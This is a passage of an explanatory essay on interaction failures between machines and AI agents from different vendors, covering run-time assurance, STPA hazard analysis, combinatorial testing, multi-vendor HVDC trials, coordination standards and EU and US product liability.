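When there is no time to ask, engineers can put a simple, trusted controller next to the complex one. This is called run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a verified fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them.

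1. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module checks whether the action could lead somewhere from which the fallback could no longer keep the machine safe.
3. If not, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over.
4. Once the machine is safe and stable again, the decision module can hand control back.

The decision module has to switch to the fallback early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second and its fallback is to brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, and a delay of 0.2 seconds before braking adds 0.4 metres, so the module must switch at least 1.4 metres from an obstacle. If engineers can guarantee only half that braking, the distance rises to 2.4 metres. A weak fallback therefore makes the more capable controller less useful, because the robot will stop in places where it could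 have carried on safely. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by giving a mobile robot several fallbacks and choosing between them as conditions change. Their design kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when a learned controller was driving.

This design is attractive because its safety argument doesn't depend on the high-performance controller. A vendor can retrain the controller every five hours, and the guarantee still holds as long as the fallback and the decision module stay the same.

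#### Results in fighter aircraft

The clearest record of success comes from a system without any learned code. Auto GCAS monitors a human pilot's flying in an F-16 fighter and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, quotes its researcher Hobbs describing the system as run-time assurance that switches to a backup control. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the principle is the same whether a person or a neural network is flying. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives what looks like a slightly older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, but an aircraft pulling up just before it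 hits the ground is fairly strong evidence that the system worked.

Learned code has flown an aircraft with a similar safeguard. The Air Force and the research agency DARPA put AI in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16. The Air Current reports that the aircraft kept its "safety trips", a system from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits, during these flights. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. The core safeguard stayed the same while the learned code changed, as the design intends.

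AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a human-piloted F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour in mock dogfights. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. In *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, Ryan (2026) describes later flights in which the X-62A used an infrared sensor to steer itself towards a T-38 jet.

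The safeguard may not be the only reason a test aircraft of this kind stays safe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses one with a human safety pilot who can take over at any time, which few delivery robots will have on board. Still, Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) describe Simplex as an emerging way to bring AI and other unverified software into aircraft, and both NASA and the standards body ASTM have published guidelines for it.

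### The fallback is also a behaviour

Most of this work protects one machine from its own controller. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier safety filters focus on a single vehicle, such as whether it avoids collisions and stays on the road. When machines from several vendors share a space, each machine's fallback is another behaviour the others have to handle, and it occurs rarely and without warning. In Virginia, the fallback to backup power protected each data centre but strained the grid.

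For example, one robot might follow another down a corridor, both travelling at 2 metres per second. The rear robot needs 1.4 metres to stop, including its delay. Its vendor has watched the front robot brake many times and found that it always takes 1 metre, so a gap of 0.4 metres would be just enough, and the vendor chooses 0.6 to be safe. One day the front robot's decision module switches to its fallback, which works exactly as engineers verified but brakes twice as hard, stopping the robot in half a metre. The rear robot would have needed a gap of 0.9 metres, so it runs into the front one.

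Adding a fallback to the airlock is no easier. Door 1's learned controller now waits for slow trolleys, but the lock relies on the door being shut within ten seconds. The vendor could add a fallback that always starts to shut the door after eight seconds. That would prevent both doors from being open at once, but it would shut door 1 on the trolley. A fallback that holds the door open while anything is in the way would protect the trolley but break the joint rule. A vendor that tests only its own door would probably choose to protect the trolley. To do both, the fallback would have to request more time from the lock, and the lock would have to grant it. That requires changing the lock, which door 1's vendor doesn't control.

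Fallbacks are simple and rarely change, so vendors could describe them in their contracts, and an integrator could check them together without repeating the check after every release. Five machines with one fallback each have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of normal and fallback operation, compared with the 248,832 combinations of versions that five vendors can produce in a year. The integrator would still have to account for everything the decision modules let the learned controllers do, but those limits would also stay fixed between releases.

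Making each machine more capable works against this. If each of the five had three fallbacks besides normal operation, similar to Jäger and colleagues' robot, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Each robot would interrupt its own work less often, but its neighbours would have to allow for more emergency behaviours.

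## Can joint tests and shared standards prevent these failures?

Monitors and fallbacks act only once the machines are running, but an integrator can look for dangerous combinations earlier, on paper and in joint tests. It makes sense to start on paper, because a test reveals a fault only if someone sets up the conditions that trigger it.

### Analysing the airlock before anyone tests it

Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), assumes that parts can cause an accident together even if none of them has failed (Leveson and Thomas, *STPA Handbook*, 2018). One of their examples comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The device therefore disabled all the company's cars on moving ferries, and the ferry system stopped until enough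 tow trucks arrived.

STPA has four steps, which for the original airlock go as follows.

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst case. Here the hazards are "both doors are open at once" and "someone is shut in for more than two minutes". Reversing each hazard gives a safety rule.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback they get. Each controller commands its own door and hears about the other door every 500 milliseconds. Nothing commands both.
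3. Take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways, which the table applies to the command "open door 1".
4. Ask why each of these might happen.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Door 1 stays shut while someone waits inside and door 2 is shut | Someone is shut in |
| Given | Door 1 opens while door 2 is open | Both doors open |
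| Given too early, too late or out of order | Door 1 opens before door 2 has finished shutting | Both doors open |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | Door 1 is still open when door 2's turn comes | Both doors open |

For the second row, the analyst asks in step 4 why controller 1 would open its door while door 2 is open. The obvious answer is that its information wrongly shows door 2 as closed. The handbook lists delayed feedback as a standard cause of this kind of error, and here the feedback can be half a second old. Leveson and Thomas also warn that when two controllers act in parallel on a shared process, each may rely on assumptions about what the other will do. An analyst who followed the steps would therefore have a good chance of finding the airlock's missing assumption without operating the doors.

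The same questions work for the repaired airlock. The lock's command is to hand over the token, which is unsafe if door 1 is still open when door 2's controller gets it. That could happen if the ten-second limit runs out and the lock treats door 1's controller as crashed. The analyst doesn't need to foresee slow trolleys or a better camera to write down that door 1 must always shut within ten seconds. The integrator could then have asked door 1's vendor to check this requirement before every release.

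Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause the others found and many more, at a lower cost. They developed the method, which is a reason to discount the claim somewhat. STPA has two limits that matter for machines from separate vendors. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts that its designers have some control over, but no designer controls both a taxi and a delivery robot. And a control structure doesn't normally show physical closeness, which was the only way the machines interacted on the crosswalk in West Hollywood, so an analyst has to think to add it.

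Learned code makes step 4 harder. *RL-STPA*, a 2026 adaptation of the method for programs that learn by trial and reward, notes that the steps fit engineered parts well but need reinterpreting for trained controllers. If door 1's controller is learned, nobody can read the rule that determines when the door opens. The first three steps are less affected because they concern what the door does, not how its controller works. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the related point that an AI may operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

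The analysis also needs repeating. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI and derives the constraint that safeguards must always match what the deployed model can do. If the vendor replaces the model every month, someone has to check that constraint each time.

### Guide words at a quarry

The University of York's guidance offers little on interactions between the parts of one system but is more useful on interactions between whole systems. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Controlling interactions with other systems* calls for developers to identify how such interactions could become unsafe and then manage them. In its practical guidance, Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat recommend working through three levels. The macro level covers the boundary of the whole system, its surroundings and the possible losses. The meso level covers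 how the machines interact, and the micro level covers each machine alone. Analysts then apply guide words such as NO, MORE, LATE and INCORRECT to the description and ask what would happen if each applied.

Javed and colleagues study a quarry where driverless haulers carry rock from a movable crusher to a fixed one, while people drive the excavator and the wheel loader that fill them. A fleet control program sends the haulers their missions over a wireless network. A worker with a handheld unit can take over one hauler at a time, for instance to remove it for repair. The researchers single out this takeover for close analysis. NO could mean that the fleet program gets no notice of the takeover and keeps sending other haulers along the same track. LATE could mean that the notice arrives only after one of them has set off. MORE could mean that a hauler joins while the site is running.

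The quarry case includes no measured results, so it shows how to ask the questions but not how many accidents the answers prevent. A quarry is also a much easier case than a street, because it has a site operator and one program that directs all the haulers.

### Testing versions in pairs

Testers still have to check the actual products for the problems identified in the analysis. If five vendors each have 12 releases, there are 248,832 possible combinations of versions, but testers can cover every pair of versions with far fewer tests. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) illustrate this with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. These can be combined in eight ways, but four well-chosen tests include every pair.

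With 12 releases each, any two vendors have 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of releases. Each test can include only one of those pairs, so at least 144 tests are needed. That number is also enough for five vendors, because each test covers one pair of releases for each of the ten pairs of vendors, and there is a known arrangement in which no pair repeats. At an hour per test, this takes six days, compared with 28 years for testing every combination of the five vendors' releases. When one vendor issues a new release, 12 more tests will pair it with every release from the other four. To cover machines that are switched off, an integrator can treat "off" as a thirteenth release, which raises the total from 144 tests to 169.

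Pairwise tests can miss any failure that occurs only when three or more particular software versions run together. Suppose the three robots that share a 16-amp charging circuit each draw 4 amps with their old software and 6 with their new software. They exceed the circuit's limit only when all three run the new software and charge at once, drawing 18 amps.

| Test | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C | Total |
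|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | Old | 12 amps |
| 2 | Old | New | New | 16 amps |
| 3 | New | Old | New | 16 amps |
| 4 | New | New | Old | 16 amps |

These four tests include every pair of versions, and all pass. But when all three robots run their new software, they draw 18 amps and trip the breaker. To be sure of catching this, a tester has to cover every group of three versions. For the five vendors, that takes at least 12³ = 1,728 tests, or 72 days at an hour each. Covering every group of four takes at least 20,736 tests, or more than two years.

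There is some evidence on how many factors tests need to combine. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) studied errors in a web browser and a web server, and estimated that tests covering all groups of four values would detect more than 95% of them. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, one or two factors cause most software failures, and NIST has seen none that needed more than six.

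These figures are encouraging, but they come from settings and inputs in ordinary software, not from machines built by separate companies. I expect shared limits to be an exception, because the number of machines needed to exceed a limit depends on the limit. If 20 robots each draw 1 amp from a circuit that carries 19, it will trip only when all 20 run at once.

Joint tests also have to cover more than software versions. The original airlock breaks its rule about once in 430 days, so 144 hour-long tests with ordinary use would have roughly a 1.4% chance of showing the fault, whatever software the doors ran. A tester would also have to vary the time between the two button presses, and would know to do so only after something like step 4 of STPA. Self-modifying agents are even harder to test, because they may have no stable versions to pair.

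### Converters from three makers

The power industry has measured what mixing vendors does. In Best Paths, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2018, three makers of converters for high-voltage direct-current links supplied models of their products, and grid operators and universities ran them together in simulation. Despouys, Burgos and colleagues, in *Assessment of interoperability in multi-vendor VSC-HVDC systems*, describe the procedure:

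1. The partners agreed on one specification for a single converter, and on a standard interface to an independent master controller. Ordinary specifications cover a whole link from one supplier.
2. The testers put each maker's model through 39 tests by itself. None passed them all, and the scores ranged from 74 to 87%. The joint tests therefore used only requirements that all three models could meet.
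3. The testers connected the models in five layouts, from a simple link to a grid with five converters. They varied the cables, the control settings, the strength of the surrounding grids and the position of each vendor's converter.
4. They ran about 1,100 simulations of events such as start-ups, voltage dips and short circuits.

They counted an interoperability issue only if the scenario worked with each vendor's converters alone and the system performed worse with a mixture. The Salesforce experiments with AI agents lacked this comparison. By that definition, 15% of the simulations, or about 165, showed an issue.

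Every scenario had worked with a single vendor, so the figure is good evidence that mixing vendors caused trouble. It is not an accident rate, because the testers chose the scenarios, beginning with stable ones and moving to harder ones. A worse result also doesn't necessarily mean that a safety rule was broken. The issues ranged from oscillating power to converters that switched off when they shouldn't have.

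Some problems came from control features that worked well when every converter had them but had unexpected effects alongside another maker's product. The makers' converters also differed in their ratings, response speeds and methods of measuring and filtering signals. A system's complexity did not reliably predict problems. Some large grids handled faults without difficulty, while some very simple and stable arrangements failed with particular combinations of vendors.

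The project solved few of the issues it found in this stage. The testers could not share one vendor's details with another without consent, so repairs that needed both vendors often stalled. Patents also kept some features out of the tests. The second stage was supposed to use real control hardware from all three vendors, but two withdrew. The testers instead connected the third vendor's hardware to copies of the controls from an existing link.

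Two Chinese grids, at Nan'ao and Zhoushan, had already combined converters from several suppliers, but one company designed the control and protection for the whole system. In *Direct current grids*, an interview published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, Despouys argues that this would not work in Europe's competitive market, where different suppliers are likely to extend a grid in stages. He concludes that converters are not "plug'n'play". Having one company design all the controls is sound engineering, but it works by removing most of what makes the system multi-vendor.

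### Sealed models and InterOPERA

Vendors can take part in joint tests without revealing their designs if they supply sealed models. In the version that the industry is now adopting, this works as follows:

1. The vendor takes the controller's program, often the same code that runs in the field, and adds a short wrapper. The wrapper lists the inputs, the outputs, their units and how often the program must run.
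2. The vendor compiles everything into a file that a computer can run but that hides the source code.
3. The tester loads the file into a simulated grid, alongside files from other vendors.
4. At each step the simulator gives every file the latest voltages and currents, and each file returns its converter's next command.

Listing the units guards against the kind of mistake that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter. But a sealed model shows only that two products disturb each other, not why. The files can also be awkward to combine. *EMT modelling and simulation of grid following converters in Modelica* (2026) notes that vendors' files are typically tied to particular simulation programs, and that few commercial programs have adopted the common interface.

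InterOPERA, which began in January 2023, is trying to solve these problems. CORDIS's *Enabling interoperability of multi-vendor HVDC grids* lists its initial members as four makers of direct-current equipment, two wind turbine makers, eight grid operators and three wind farm developers. The members designed a test grid with five terminals and 2-gigawatt stations, to run as a simulation connected to real control hardware. They also put much effort into the obstacles that had held up Best Paths. By June 2024 they were on the fourth draft of an agreement on roles and duties, and a task force was working on patents. The project's public documents, which CORDIS also lists, include standard requirements for vendors' models and a standard process for studying how converters interact.

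By 2026 seven vendors had supplied template models and copies of control hardware to two laboratories, at TU Delft and the French grid operator RTE. *Testing models and physical CP replicas prior to interaction studies* (2026) reports that the sealed models ran together in two simulation programs without numerical conflicts, which made the first multi-vendor interaction tests possible. The hardware worked in two real-time simulators with one vendor at a time, but limits on the simulators' time steps were still delaying tests with several vendors' hardware. InterOPERA has made joint tests much more practical, but these results don't show whether its specifications reduce the 15%.

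The project has also shown why the vendors' own models matter. When a fault stops the grid on land from taking a wind farm's power, a braking system burns off the surplus, and vendors build these systems differently. Pouget, Krajisnik and colleagues found in *Modelling and Coordination of Dynamic Braking Systems for Multi-vendor Multi-terminal HVDC Grids* that a basic generic model works well for a link between two points but can show false behaviour in a larger grid. An integrator who tested only with generic models could therefore get false alarms or miss real faults.

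*Interoperability in HVDC systems based on partially open software*, from CIGRE, the international association of power engineers, proposes opening the upper levels of a converter's control program. These levels have the most influence on how the converter interacts with neighbouring equipment, and they tend to contain fewer trade secrets than the code close to the hardware. The proposal also includes an integrator to coordinate the tests and a record of software versions that every party can see. This seems a sensible compromise, although CIGRE calls the topic contentious.

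ENTSO-E's *Standardized control interface for HVDC SIL/HIL conformity tests* (2020) explains that European law already requires interaction studies for such grids. The technique would carry over to robots and AI agents, though who could require such studies there is a question of governance. A language model that a vendor offers over the internet is already sealed in a sense, because testers can send it messages without seeing its weights. But while a file stays the same after the test, the vendor can replace an online model the next day.

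### Warehouse robots: VDA 5050

Joint tests need products that already exist, while a standard can define part of the interface before anyone builds them. How many failures the standard prevents depends on which part it defines. Message format is the easiest part to agree on. It is harder to agree on what the messages mean, which machine goes first, and a safety rule for the whole system.

VDA 5050, a standard from the German car industry's association, lets one control program direct driverless vehicles from different makers in factories and warehouses. In version 2 (2022), the program sends each vehicle a route made of points and the stretches between them. The vehicle may drive only on the part the program has released, and it receives the rest as a preview. A program that never releases one stretch to two vehicles at once does the same job as the lock in the airlock.

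The standard covers a fair amount of meaning as well as format. It sets units for positions and speeds and defines common actions such as picking up a load or starting to charge. It doesn't specify which vehicle goes first, so whoever writes the control program has to decide that and prevent deadlocks. Vehicles report emergency stops through the standard, but protecting people still depends on each vehicle's own sensors and brakes, which fall under separate safety standards. Version 2 also doesn't coordinate two control programs from different companies in the same building.

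The public evidence that shared standards work comes mostly from demonstrations. At events in Dortmund since 2021, vehicles from several makers have taken orders from a shared control program. These events show that the messages get through and the vehicles act on them. But a demonstration lasting a few days can't reveal much about a fault that appears once a year.

### Drones: ASTM F3548

ASTM F3548, a 2021 standard, goes further by letting competing drone operators plan flights in the same airspace without a central controller. Each operator uses its own or a supplier's planning program, and the programs share a directory of who has plans where.

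1. The program describes a planned flight as blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time.
2. It asks the directory which other flights are nearby and gets their details from the other operators' programs.
3. If it finds no conflict, it files the plan together with a code for the current version of every nearby plan.
4. The directory accepts the filing only if the codes are complete and up to date.

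The last step adds a check that the original airlock lacked. Suppose operators A and B both want the same block of air at 3 p.m. Both look at 2:50 and find it unclaimed, just as each airlock door detected that the other was closed. A files first. The directory then refuses B's filing because it lacks the code for A's plan, and B has to look again.

The standard therefore covers meaning and much of priority. An urgent flight, such as one for the emergency services, can take priority over a delivery, though regulators decide the ranking. The standard's safety rule is that flight plans should not conflict unless the regulator allows it. Programs must also warn each other when a drone leaves its planned airspace. The standard doesn't cover last-second collision avoidance, and the directory doesn't include drones whose operators haven't joined.

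F3548 has the best evidence of the three standards, because competitors rely on it for real flights. In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in shared airspace around Dallas using this kind of coordination. InterUSS, an open-source project, provides software for the directory. It also provides automated tests that run several companies' planning programs against each other, so a company can repeat a joint test after an update. The Dallas flights show that rivals can share plans without revealing everything to each other. But they involve only a few willing operators and a supervising regulator, so they don't yet show how the system would cope with heavy traffic.

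### AI agents: A2A

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies, and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and how others should prove their identity. Another agent can then send it a task, track the task's status and receive the results without seeing the first agent's memory or tools.

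The A2A protocol fixes the format of the exchange and a little of the meaning. Every agent can recognise a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed", but the protocol does not define what counts as completing a particular task, and agents describe their skills largely in ordinary language. If one agent reports that a discount is "approved", A2A transmits the word but does not establish whether a committee approved the discount or a manager only liked the idea. The protocol has rules for identity and access, but none for which of two agents should give way, and no safety rule for a group of agents.

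The wide support for A2A is evidence that companies want a common way to connect agents, and working connections show that the format works, but neither is evidence of fewer interaction failures. The agents in the Salesforce experiments already had a directory and a way to exchange messages, yet many failed to ask for help or misunderstood what the others knew.

A2A also would not have stopped the five agents from exceeding their joint cap when they compensated an unhappy customer. The company would still have to make every agent check a running total before paying, much as F3548 requires every operator to check the directory before filing a plan.

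## Who is responsible when no single machine was at fault?

Joint tests and shared standards will miss some interaction failures, and eventually one of those failures will hurt somebody. In most countries the default rule is liability for fault, which means the injured person has to show that a particular party was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. That is hard when every company can show that its machine met its specification.

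### An injury in the airlock

Suppose a contractor in the European Union, acting as the integrator, buys two doors and a lock from three vendors, sets the lock's time limit to ten seconds and sells the airlock to a laboratory. A year later, door 1's vendor installs the update that makes the door wait for slow trolleys, and one twelve-second passage leaves both doors open for two seconds. The laboratory is using a toxic vapour that day, and enough reaches a worker in the corridor to put them in hospital.

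Each company has an answer to the charge of carelessness.

| Company | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Door 1's vendor | The new version hit nothing in 10,000 recorded passages, and nobody had mentioned a ten-second limit |
| Door 2's vendor | The door opened only when its controller had the token |
| The lock's vendor | The lock applied the limit that the integrator had set |
| The integrator | Door 1 had shut after six seconds for a year, and nobody announced a change |

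Some of these answers are weaker than others. The integrator relied on behaviour that no contract guaranteed, and door 1's vendor changed the door's timing without asking who depended on it. But the worker has to convince a court that a specific company was careless. Suppose a judge is certain that exactly one company was careless, and thinks there is a 40% chance it was the integrator, a 40% chance it was door 1's vendor and a 20% chance it was the lock's vendor. A US civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely true than not, and many European courts require more than that. None of these chances is above 50%, so the worker loses against all three companies.

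Courts sometimes relax this rule. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third, and nobody could tell whose pellet had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. This approach helps a claimant who can show that every defendant was careless but not which one caused the injury. In an interaction failure, the cause may be clear, but the claimant can't show that anyone was careless.

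Product liability makes this easier in part because it is strict, so the claimant has to show that a product was defective but not that a company was careless. The claimant still has to identify the defective product. Each door did what its vendor intended, but an airlock with both doors open is plainly not as safe as people expect. The claim therefore depends largely on whether the law treats the combination as a product and somebody as its maker.

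### Three EU laws and their dates

Three EU laws are relevant to this case. The Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) sets safety requirements for machines before they go on sale. The AI Act of 2024 does the same for certain AI systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed it considerably in July 2026. The Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) determines who pays after an injury. As of early December 2026, the main relevant provisions had not yet taken effect.

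| Law | What begins | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Liability for products first sold or used from this date | 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety requirements for new machinery | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | AI requirements modelled on the AI Act | By 2 August 2028 |

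A directive also has to be written into national law, and some countries are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria had only a draft and no government bill before parliament. Until a country passes its law, an injured person generally can't base a claim against a private company directly on the directive.

### Several machines treated as one

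The Machinery Regulation comes closest to recognising interaction failures. Its definition of machinery includes separate machines that serve the same end and are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". The two doors and the lock fit that description. Whoever assembles such a system and sells it under their own name is its manufacturer, and so is a company that assembles one for its own use. The manufacturer must assess the risks, including those from interactions between the machines, and sign a declaration accepting responsibility for the whole system.

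This gives the airlock an integrator with legal duties, but it doesn't cover the crosswalk in West Hollywood, because a taxi and a delivery robot don't serve the same end. The Regulation also excludes motor vehicles. Another clause requires machinery to be built so that connecting another device to it does not lead to a hazardous situation. No useful airlock door can meet that requirement if it is read literally. The clause appears under the heading "Protection against corruption", so its drafters were probably thinking mainly of tampering and damaged data.

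The Regulation has stricter rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". If machine learning of this kind performs a safety function, the manufacturer needs an assessment by an outside body. The risk assessment must cover the ways the manufacturer can foresee the behaviour evolving, and the machine must not change its own settings, even while learning, if that could create a hazard. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the Regulation does not define how the behaviour evolves. Door 1 is therefore a borderline case, because its controller is learned code but the vendor trains it elsewhere and nothing in it changes between releases. Mahler also doubts that manufacturers can easily keep a learning robot within a predefined task and space, as the Regulation requires, because users often decide what a robot does and where.

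A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, and whoever makes one takes on a manufacturer's duties for the machine it affects. For the airlock's update to count, three things would have to be true:

1. The manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned the change.
2. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. Dealing with it requires new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

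Door 1's vendor planned the update, so the door by itself does not meet the first condition. The airlock may meet it, because its manufacturer is the integrator, who did not foresee the update. But the obvious repair is a longer time limit, or a way for door 1 to request more time, and neither is clearly a new protective device. The update that made the airlock dangerous may therefore not trigger a new assessment.

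### The AI Act after the July amendment

The AI Act's heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems. The Act has its own definition of substantial modification, which covers changes that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

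The Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The two delivery robots that learn from each other at a doorway form a kind of loop, but neither robot's output is biased in the usual sense, and the rule seems aimed at a system that learns from its own mistakes. The third rule applies more directly, because it requires providers to monitor their systems in use and, where relevant, analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. But it gives a provider no right to the other systems' records, so door 1's vendor would have to analyse the interaction using only its own.

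Before July, the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to AI that performs safety functions in machinery. The July amendment moved machinery out of most of the Act and required the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. That is mostly right, because the requirements to carry over include the rules on feedback loops and monitoring. They don't include the AI Act's definition of substantial modification, so machinery keeps its own narrower definition, which may not cover the airlock's update.

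The amendment also redefined a safety component as one that has a safety purpose, or whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. Door 1's controller probably qualifies, since avoiding collisions with people is a safety purpose. But a component meant only for convenience would qualify only under the second part of the definition, and an interaction failure can happen without any component malfunctioning. Many AI agents are outside the high-risk rules, probably including the five that together overpaid an unhappy customer.

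### Who pays the worker under EU law?

Under the Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, the worker has to prove that a product was defective, that the worker suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm.

The integrator is the easiest company to claim against. Courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, and two open airlock doors look like an obvious malfunction of the airlock. Courts must also presume a defect if a mandatory safety requirement was breached, so the worker would have a stronger case if the integrator had never assessed how the doors and the lock interact. Once the defect is established, courts presume that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. The integrator may try to rebut each presumption.

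It could reply that the airlock was sound when it was sold and that the update made it defective. That defence fails if the update was within the integrator's control, which includes any update by another company that the integrator authorised or consented to. An integrator that agreed to automatic updates therefore answers for them. One that never agreed to anything has a better defence, which is an unfortunate incentive. (The worker could still argue that the ten-second limit was a defect from the first day.)

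Door 1's vendor can't use that defence, because it supplied the update itself. It could also escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but one joint test with a slow trolley would have revealed it. Its better argument is that the door was not defective. In deciding whether it was, courts must consider any ability the door has to keep learning, and the foreseeable effect on it of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A company that sells doors for airlocks can expect them to be used with a lock that has a time limit. But this wording covers the lock's effect on the door, and the trouble came from the door's effect on the airlock. A court may consider all the circumstances, so it could take that effect into account too, but the worker can't rely on that. As a component maker, the vendor can also escape liability by proving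 that the integrator's design was to blame.

Door 2's vendor probably won't be held responsible. The lock's vendor faces some risk of it, because a lock made for airlocks could have checked that door 1 was shut before granting the token.

If a court finds the integrator and door 1's vendor both liable for €100,000, the worker can collect the full amount from either. Whoever pays can then seek a share from the other under national law. This protects the worker because the companies must settle their shares between themselves and bear the risk that one of them is bankrupt.

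The Directive is much less useful when nobody is injured. It covers damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not property used only for work, so the laboratory could not claim for contaminated samples. It also does not cover money lost without such damage. A family could claim if an AI agent deleted their photographs, but not if it overspent their travel budget. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell agents, and reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

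Older products are another gap in liability. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs a door sold before 9 December 2026, apparently even if its software changes later, unless the change is substantial. Under that directive, a producer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, as it does when a bad update introduces it.

### Which records would the worker need?

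The presumptions help the worker only after some evidence shows that both doors were open. Four records would matter most, but the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep only some of them.

| Record | What it would show | Required for |
|---|---|---|
| Times at which each door opened and shut | Both doors were open together | No general requirement |
| Versions of safety software installed on door 1 | The door changed before the accident | 5 years |
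| Door 1's safety decisions | Why the door waited twelve seconds | 1 year, if the controller counts as self-evolving |
| The integrator's risk assessment | Whether anyone considered a slow door | 10 years |

Vendors must keep decision data for one year, but the worker has three years to sue, so a vendor could lawfully delete the data before the claim arrives. The Regulation requires the software and decision logs only so that manufacturers can prove compliance to the authorities. Mahler points out that the same data would be crucial after an accident and that access to it could be difficult, though other laws might compel disclosure.

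The Product Liability Directive is one such law. If the worker makes a plausible case, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and a defendant that refuses faces a presumption that its product was defective. But the duty extends only to defendants and to evidence they actually have. To obtain door 2's log, the worker may have to sue door 2's vendor, which did nothing wrong, or rely on national rules about evidence from third parties. A vendor that recorded nothing has nothing to disclose. (Even a complete set of logs can leave the order of events uncertain if the clocks disagree.)

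### The same accident in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, so the result would depend on where the laboratory was. Courts in many states consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The worker's lawyer could easily propose such a design, such as a lock that checks that a door is shut before releasing the token.

It is harder to establish whose design that should have been. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of state law by the American Law Institute, makes the supplier of a sound component liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the whole product defective. Door 1's vendor would probably escape liability if it knew nothing about the lock, but perhaps not if its engineers had helped to set it up. This rule suits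 a maker of screws better than a vendor that keeps changing its component after somebody else has built it in.

As in Europe, the integrator is therefore the most likely to pay. If the laboratory had assembled the airlock itself, however, nobody would pay full damages for the design of the combined system. State workers' compensation schemes generally pay injured employees limited benefits whether or not anyone was careless, and in return bar them from suing their employer. The component rule would protect the vendors. Under the EU Directive, the laboratory would count as the airlock's manufacturer, although some European countries also have accident schemes that restrict claims against employers.

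American lawyers can also demand documents before trial from their opponents and, by subpoena, from other companies, which makes it easier to assemble a joint log. But many states have limited joint liability, so each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, and if one is bankrupt, the worker bears that share of the loss. American courts also disagree about whether software sold by itself is a product, which matters more for AI agents than for doors.

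#### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some software changes before anyone makes them. Congress confirmed this power in December 2022. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

1. A description of the changes it intends to make.
2. The methods it will use to develop and test them, with the results each new version must achieve.
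3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any version that stays within it without filing a new application. This suits learned code because the regulator approves limits on change instead of one frozen version.

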